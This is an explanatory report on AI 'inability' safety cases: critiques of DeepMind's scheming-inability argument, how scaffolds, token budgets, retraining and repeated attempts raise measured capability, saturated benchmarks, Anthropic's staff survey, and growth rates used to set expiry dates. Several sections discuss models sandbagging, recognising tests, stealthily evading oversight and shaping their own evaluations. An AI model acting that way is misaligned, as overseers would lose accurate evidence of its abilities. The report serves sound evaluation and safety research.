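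The case also doesn't define "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people rely on. It doesn't specify which tools the model would have or who would review its work. A bounded version might claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by named teams with a stated set of tools and reviews, could not covertly cause losses above $1 billion before a stated date. DeepMind didn't publish enough detail for anyone outside the company to write such a claim.

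The reviewers also disputed the assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Staff at both companies caused this harm without stealth, because they had privileged access and the usual checks failed.

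CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the assumption as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its losses were less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents suggest that a scheming model might need much less stealth than the most skilled human saboteur, because it would only have to get one bad change past a tired reviewer. They don't show that it would need none, since both were accidents and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate and covert harm.

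Barrett and colleagues then assessed how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these capabilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

The gap has several causes. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, so together the tests provided much less evidence than eleven independent ones would. A model that understood its situation could also fail them by giving up too easily or using its tools badly. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but employees would use it with instructions, tools and perhaps a memory of earlier sessions. If the instructions state where the model is running and what it can access, it doesn't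 need to work that out. The reviewers drew up their own outline of such a system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered one of them.

The reviewers also doubt that such tests could ever be enough. They note that for systems that can cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing that with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Practically no inability argument for an advanced model would meet this standard, because engineers don't understand a model's behavior the way they understand why a wing stays on. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the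 state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

How much these faults matter depends on what DeepMind used the case for. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had contributed to the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was purely exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standards for a deployment decision. Some of the missing detail would be forgivable in a research paper. But the model's official documentation cites the case, so readers could easily have taken it as a reason to believe the model was safe.

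The most troubling criticism, which would apply even to a perfectly worded case, is that DeepMind based its argument on the absence of capabilities that AI developers are working to add. DeepMind's own engineers are trying to add some of them to the next version. An agent with better situational awareness needs less supervision and can do more useful work. Stealth requires planning and creativity, which customers want. Deceiving people requires an understanding of what they believe, which also makes a chatbot better at conversation.

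A developer in DeepMind's position has less excuse for missing such a change than the courts that put their files online, because it knows what its engineers are working on and roughly when they expect to finish. DeepMind limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months. But Barrett and colleagues found that it had not tied this limit to anything measurable, or explained what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. DeepMind could have named a score on the awareness tests above which the argument would no longer apply, or a planned feature, such as memory that lasts between sessions, that would require a new case before release.

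## Testing whether the model really cannot

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have failed on purpose. The tester may also have given it a poor prompt, too little computing power or too few attempts, or chosen a task that doesn't reflect how the model could actually cause harm. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case therefore took Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores as only weak evidence of what it could do in use. Testing an inability claim mostly means ruling out these other explanations.

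### Prompts and tools

Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, could speed up a piece of machine-learning code. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software surrounding the model), but it reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from a result that would take an expert just under 8 hours to one that would take more than 40.

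In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed how people had improved finished models through tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and extra training data. They compared these improvements by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. The estimate was more than five times as much for most improvements and more than 20 times for some. They ran no experiments, and their figures describe the models of 2023.

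A poor scaffold can also make a rare ability look absent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. With the test's own scaffold, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of that software using 21 of the flaws, and no other model gained full control with any of them. But one other model succeeded with two flaws when it ran in a proprietary scaffold. A developer who had tested that model only with the test's own scaffold would have reported a score of zero.

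Better prompts don't always matter this much. Telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests raised its score on a common programming benchmark only from 80.8% to 81.4%.

A tester can try several scaffolds, including any that an attacker could buy, and read the transcripts of failed attempts to see what went wrong. Anthropic had a Claude model compare results across its tests of Opus 4.6, which revealed grading failures and problems with how Opus 4.6 submitted its answers. Anthropic didn't think these problems changed the overall picture, but such problems can cause a success to be recorded as a failure. Testing before release also can't cover scaffolds written afterward.

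### Computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt may use. A model that reaches the limit counts as having failed, even if it was making progress.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, measured how much the token limit affects models' success at hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so tests at the lower limit had missed successes that almost any attacker could afford. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's separate tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100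 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and getting this gain took no particular technical skill.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in hacking and software engineering, a model needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. The institute also estimated the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that leading models could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with 50 million. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

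Extra computing doesn't help with every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed six models much more computing than usual on five tests outside hacking.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
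| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models. The mathematics test had only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems. The two computing tests already allowed large budgets, which leaves less room for improvement. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens made almost no difference.

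The remedy is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising, and to publish the whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if, at the current rate, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. A flat curve is better evidence, but only about one way of using the tokens. The model might score higher on the same budget with a different scaffold.

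### Further training

Further training is cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss tried to find out in detail what an attacker could gain by retraining the model. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none of them and lost no general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into published procedures for it to practise on. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, kept the professional-level exercises for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

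The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it wouldn't answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after training on that task. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal.

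The hacking training raised the model's score on the professional exercises only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the model stayed below o3. Web access also hardly helped, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on examples of successful attacks and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

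This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, because OpenAI tried to break its own claim with training methods that few attackers could match. It may not have tried everything, though. Wallace and colleagues say their data sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they found little difference between gpt-oss and a similar model whose developers had not cut back the biology data in this way, so an attacker might not gain much by restoring it.

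The hacking failures are less reassuring than the scores make them seem, because most had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolds may well fix such faults, and developers of ordinary coding assistants have good reason to build better scaffolds.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate left is

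$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails at a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet an attacker who made 300 attempts with it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

To make a strong claim, a tester therefore needs to make far more attempts than the attacker. If both make the same number and the tester never succeeds, the attacker could still have up to a 95% chance of success. If the tester makes ten times as many attempts without succeeding, this limit falls to 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 58 times as many, which is why the claim about the $1,000 attacker and the water company required such expensive testing.

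These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a wrong tool setting defeats every attempt, a hundred failures are no more evidence than one, and an attacker with the right setting might succeed on the first try. It's better to vary the tasks, prompts and scaffolds across attempts. Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker learns from each failure, which gives them a better chance next time.

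Testers should report results for each task as well as the average, because an attacker who can choose among many targets needs only the easy ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. Some exercises would presumably take only a few attempts, while the model might never solve others.

Making many attempts helps an attacker only if they can recognise a success. In hacking this is usually easy, because the attacker can see whether the attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of this feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is on the high side, because it counts a correct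 answer that the model later replaced with a wrong one. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without, but it made no significant difference on the other three tests.

A person who asks a model for 300 versions of a laboratory procedure can't check them so easily, because each check takes materials and perhaps weeks of work. Some hacking is hard to repeat too. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts are realistic for a well-funded attacker searching published code on a private computer, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. So the number of attempts an inability claim covers should depend on how much time and money the attacker needs to check each one, and on the risk of being noticed.

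### Proxy tasks that miss the real route

Even a very long series of attempts is of little use if the proxy task tests the wrong thing. ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, gives models 898 known software flaws. For each, the model must take control of a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview retrieved the text in 226 cases but used the given flaw in only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 retrieved the text in 36 cases and used the given flaw in only 15.

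The official score counts only successes by the intended route, which makes sense for measuring skill at exploiting a particular flaw. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, and the official scores leave out nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes and more than half of Opus 4.6's. Someone testing a claim that a model cannot do some harm should count every route to that harm.

In biology, testers may not know every route to harm. Anthropic admits that it has limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. In one of its tests, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. No model could reliably do both. This result is useful evidence about attackers who have to buy from a supplier that screens orders, but not about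 those who have another source.

A tester can ask people who know how real attacks work to look for missing routes, but this won't cover routes that nobody has thought of.

### Sandbagging

More attempts and bigger budgets don't help if the model is failing on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this by randomly sampling 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Claude model graded them for refusals, deliberate errors and any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered either. Researchers read the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. But Anthropic conceded, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check if the model never put it into words.

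Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks a better defence is to compare dangerous tasks with related harmless ones. If a model does well at ordinary biology but strangely badly at the dangerous kind, the tester should ask why. Opus 4.6 showed this kind of mismatch. It scored 0.60 on questions about engineering harmless organisms, compared with 0.52 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But experts who used Opus 4.6 to help write a procedure for reconstructing a virus made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5.

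The experts with Opus 4.6 had three days and the others had four, which could explain the difference without sandbagging. A tester who uses such comparisons to detect sandbagging needs to keep the conditions the same.

Further training that rewards the model for succeeding can also help reveal what it can do. But if the model still fails, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the training failed to reveal it. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use even when it didn't mention the difference.

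A capable model may also help with its own testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing it. They acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence its own results in this way. They didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because they had found no evidence that it had such aims.

### When the model passes the tests

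A test saturates when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every exercise in Cybench, a standard hacking test, when it had 30 attempts at each. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on some of its hacking tests because without the limit they succeed too often for the institute to estimate how long a task they can handle. The limit lets the institute compare models, but it also makes them all look weaker than they are.

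Inability arguments depend on tests that the model fails, so saturation is a particular problem for them. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On one set of tests, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another test, the cutoff was making a small language model train four times as fast, and Opus 4.6 made it train 34 times as fast. The model failed a few of the hardest tasks, but Anthropic concluded that most of the automated tests no longer gave useful evidence and said it would probably stop using them.

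The model passed these tests, but Anthropic found that it still failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Passing therefore didn't prove that the model could replace a researcher. But Anthropic could no longer use most of its measurements to argue that the model couldn't, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

The survey asked whether three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools would, more likely than not, enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's area. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives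 the final result as none out of 16.

Mowshowitz objected that the follow-up might have reminded people how important it was not to say yes. He also thought Anthropic had asked the wrong question, since a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold should stop anyone from ruling out that it had. He quoted Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Mowshowitz himself agreed with the decision to release the model, but not with the process.

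METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the survey after Anthropic used it again in a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would still have been none out of 16. METR also criticised the small sample and the wording, which introduced the main question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It doubted that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because its earlier research had found that they often don't.

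METR thought that contacting only the five employees could have biased the result, because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR (2026) still said in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and assumed the correction in its updated review.

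METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed without that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not.

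The survey was therefore poor support for a conclusion that was probably right. Anthropic also limited the harm that could result if the conclusion was wrong. If the model had crossed the threshold, it would have needed stronger security, which it already had, and a published argument that any misaligned goals would not lead to serious harm. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway, because it considered the model in a "gray zone" where nobody could tell how much margin remained.

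Later models have not made the judgement easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses a different threshold, which is whether AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic lowered its confidence again in August 2026 and said its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

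Anthropic's falling confidence fits the AI Security Institute's advice that, as results approach a threshold, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease."

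## Setting a safety margin and an expiry date

An inability claim becomes less reliable over time, because newer models can do harder tasks and the price of doing any given task falls. Both trends affect a claim about what attackers could do with any available model, but a claim about one model depends mostly on price. A developer can estimate how fast each trend is moving to work out when the claim should expire.

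### How fast models are improving

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. It measures how difficult a task is rather than the time the model takes, and a model that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

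From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

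The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same approach for hacking but requires 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models the institute tested, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

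| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 21 months |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 24 months |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 14 months |
| METR, software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 11 months |

Suppose a developer had found in November 2025 that its model's hacking horizon was one eighth of the level it considered dangerous. By the institute's estimate at the time, the developer had two years before a model reached that level. Three months later, the new estimate would have shortened this to 14 months.

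Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range describes how well the curve fits past models, and it did not predict how the next two would perform. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks can't show the limit of its ability. AISI doesn't know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend.

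The institute also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A developer who revises a claim only when a model with a new name comes out would miss an improvement like this.

METR's growth rate is more certain than its estimates of each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which equals a little over four months of growth at the current rate. The times for the longest tasks are the least certain, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours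 or more and had estimated the rest. The choice of tasks adds further error, which METR (2026) says is often a factor of two in both directions.

Even the growth rate depends on the kind of curve assumed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) if growth is exponential, but other curves fit the data about as well. The choice of curve barely affects a forecast for next month, but it could greatly change one for two years ahead.

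Neither organisation's measure shows when a model first becomes dangerous, because an attacker may only need to succeed occasionally. METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be reliable at a particular harmful task even if that task takes people longer than the model's horizon.

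### Calculating an expiry date

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that it falls by a factor of about 13 each year.

Suppose a harmful task costs *c* dollars today, an attacker has *b* dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the task costs $c/f^t$. The attacker can afford it when this equals *b*, which happens after

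$$t = \frac{\ln(c/b)}{\ln(f)}$$

years. If the task costs $100,000, the attacker has $1,000 and the cost falls 13-fold a year, then

$$t = \frac{\ln(100)}{\ln(13)} \approx \frac{4.61}{2.56} \approx 1.8$$

An attacker with $10,000 could afford the same task after about eleven months. At this rate, costs would meet Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule for surveillance about every eleven months.

Even 1.8 years is too long for most claims. If *c* is the average cost of one success over many independent attempts, an attacker who can spend exactly *c* already has about a 63% chance of succeeding. To keep the chance below 5%, as in the claim about the water company, the average cost has to be at least 19.5 times the budget. The calculation becomes

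$$t = \frac{\ln(100/19.5)}{\ln(13)} \approx 0.64$$

which is less than eight months. The claim also depends on how well the developer measured *c*. If a better scaffold could do the task for $10,000, the average cost would be only ten times the budget, and the 5% claim would already be false.

The 13-fold rate may not apply to the task. Rates differ widely even between benchmarks. Epoch found that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. The 1.8 years in the first calculation would become just over one year at a rate of 80-fold a year, and 4.2 years at threefold a year.

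Computing may also be only part of the cost. If $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for laboratory materials, cheaper AI alone cannot bring the total below $20,000, and an attacker with $1,000 would have to wait for the materials to get cheaper too. A hacking task has few such costs, so its total cost follows the price of AI more closely.

Progress can also be faster on easy tasks than on hard ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A developer who measured growth over the easier range would set the expiry date for a longer task too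 early.

A better approach is to measure the rate on a proxy for the harmful task itself. The developer can give each new model the same proxy task, divide the total cost by the number of successes, and see how fast the cost per success falls. With only a few models the estimate will be rough, so it seems prudent to use the faster of this rate and the benchmark rate.

### Sudden jumps

This method doesn't work until some model succeeds, and even if that model rarely does, its successor can succeed often. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks on the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built 181 working attacks and got most of the way to another 29.

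Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. If both models made about the same number of attempts at the same price, the cost of a success fell roughly 90-fold in those two months. At a rate of 13-fold a year, that drop would have taken 21 months. The comparison is rough, since a more capable model usually costs more per attempt. But even if each attempt by Mythos Preview cost five times as much, the cost of a success would still have fallen about 18-fold.

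A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was accurate for Opus 4.6, but as a prediction about Anthropic's next model it would have been wrong within weeks.

Partial successes can give some warning. In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, the highest being complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused many crashes at the two lowest levels but only one at the third and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level ten times. A developer who recorded only complete control would have scored Opus 4.6 at zero and had no trend to extrapolate. The lower-level crashes showed that Opus 4.6 could start an attack, but they were little evidence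 that the next model would complete one.

Extrapolation can also produce absurdly early dates. In a simulation, Cheng and colleagues had models attack smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) and added up the money the models could have stolen. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the total has doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. But the test has only 12 contracts and Mythos Preview exploited all of them, so a better model could add to the total only by taking more money from each. Anthropic had earlier expected the growth to level off eventually, but it has instead sped up from a doubling time of 1.1 months.

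Forecasts that allow for uncertainty can still be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

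AI may also be speeding up its own development, in which case any fixed rate will become out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the increase.

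### Ways of setting a margin

A developer can allow for some of this by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, for example when it crosses a lower early-warning threshold. The gap between the two levels has to cover any growth in capability before the next test and during the developer's response, as well as any measurement error.

Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs three more months to put safeguards in place. If the model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it could grow 5.7-fold in those nine months. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the warning threshold should be about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. For a dangerous level of 40 hours, that is about three hours, or about eight hours if the doubling time is eight months. Neither margin would have covered a 90-fold jump like the one in the Firefox test.

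People can also disagree about whether a model has passed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The disagreement mattered less because the threshold was only a warning. If it had been about the dangerous level itself, Anthropic might already have been running models without the safeguards they needed.

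Another way is to test at fixed intervals. Anthropic's policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has met such a deadline, and staff can't postpone a test because they feel confident about the result. But the same interval allows more growth when progress is faster. In six months, ability grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every eight months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Review also takes time. METR published its assessment of the July models on 5 November, almost four months later, which is long enough for about one doubling at the latest rate.

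A third approach is to declare a threshold met based on a forecast. Anthropic did this in November 2026, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The threshold was AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two versions of the prospectus. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and added that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

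In a system card dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A forecast can give a developer time to prepare safeguards before a model needs them, and it's the only one of these approaches that could allow for a jump in capability that no test has yet detected. But it's harder to check. Anthropic's determination, for example, doesn't name a model, so outsiders have no test result to compare it with. A company could also predict slow progress to delay safeguards. A developer that relies on a forecast should publish the growth rate it assumed and the date it expects its models to cross the threshold, so that others can see when the forecast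 is wrong.

An expiry date is also of little use if the threshold changes. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, but anyone who claims that a model is below "the threshold" should specify which version they mean.

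Fixed intervals are the easiest of these approaches to enforce, and forecasts are the most likely to give enough warning. A developer can combine them by using a forecast to set the expiry date, but setting it no later than the next scheduled test. Some events should prompt a new test before that date.

### How cryptographers date their claims

For decades, cryptographers have made claims about what attackers cannot do as of a particular date. A careful claim specifies the resources a given kind of attacker would need to break a cipher in a given year, using the best known method.

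The calculation is simplest when the attacker has to try every key. A key of *n* bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the user's. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and colleagues considered attackers from a hacker with $400 to an intelligence agency with $300 million. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and 90 bits for new systems that had to protect information for the next 20 years.

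Those 15 extra bits are a safety margin that multiplies the attacker's work by about 33,000. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the margin lasts 22.5 years. Most AI developers couldn't build in a margin this large, because they can't make a harmful task thousands of times harder while barely affecting ordinary users.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, also gives algorithms retirement dates. RSA is a widely used system, most often with 2,048-bit keys. In a draft plan from November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging RSA at that key length after 2030 and withdrawing approval from RSA at every length after 2035. An AI developer could similarly set one date after which no new project should rely on a claim, and a later date by which existing projects must stop relying on it.

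RSA's safety margin is less certain than one based on the time needed to try every key. An attacker can break RSA much faster by factoring a very large number, so the recommended key length depends on the best published factoring method. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible, and mathematicians already know of one that would work on a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. NIST chose its retirement dates with such machines in mind.

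### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

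Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

The lack of detail makes it hard to judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies and British officials said there was no immediate threat, and EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports a US statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method. Bloomingbit, citing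 the Financial Times, reported that the research did not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. These accounts are compatible, because a weakness can make an attack much easier but still impractical.

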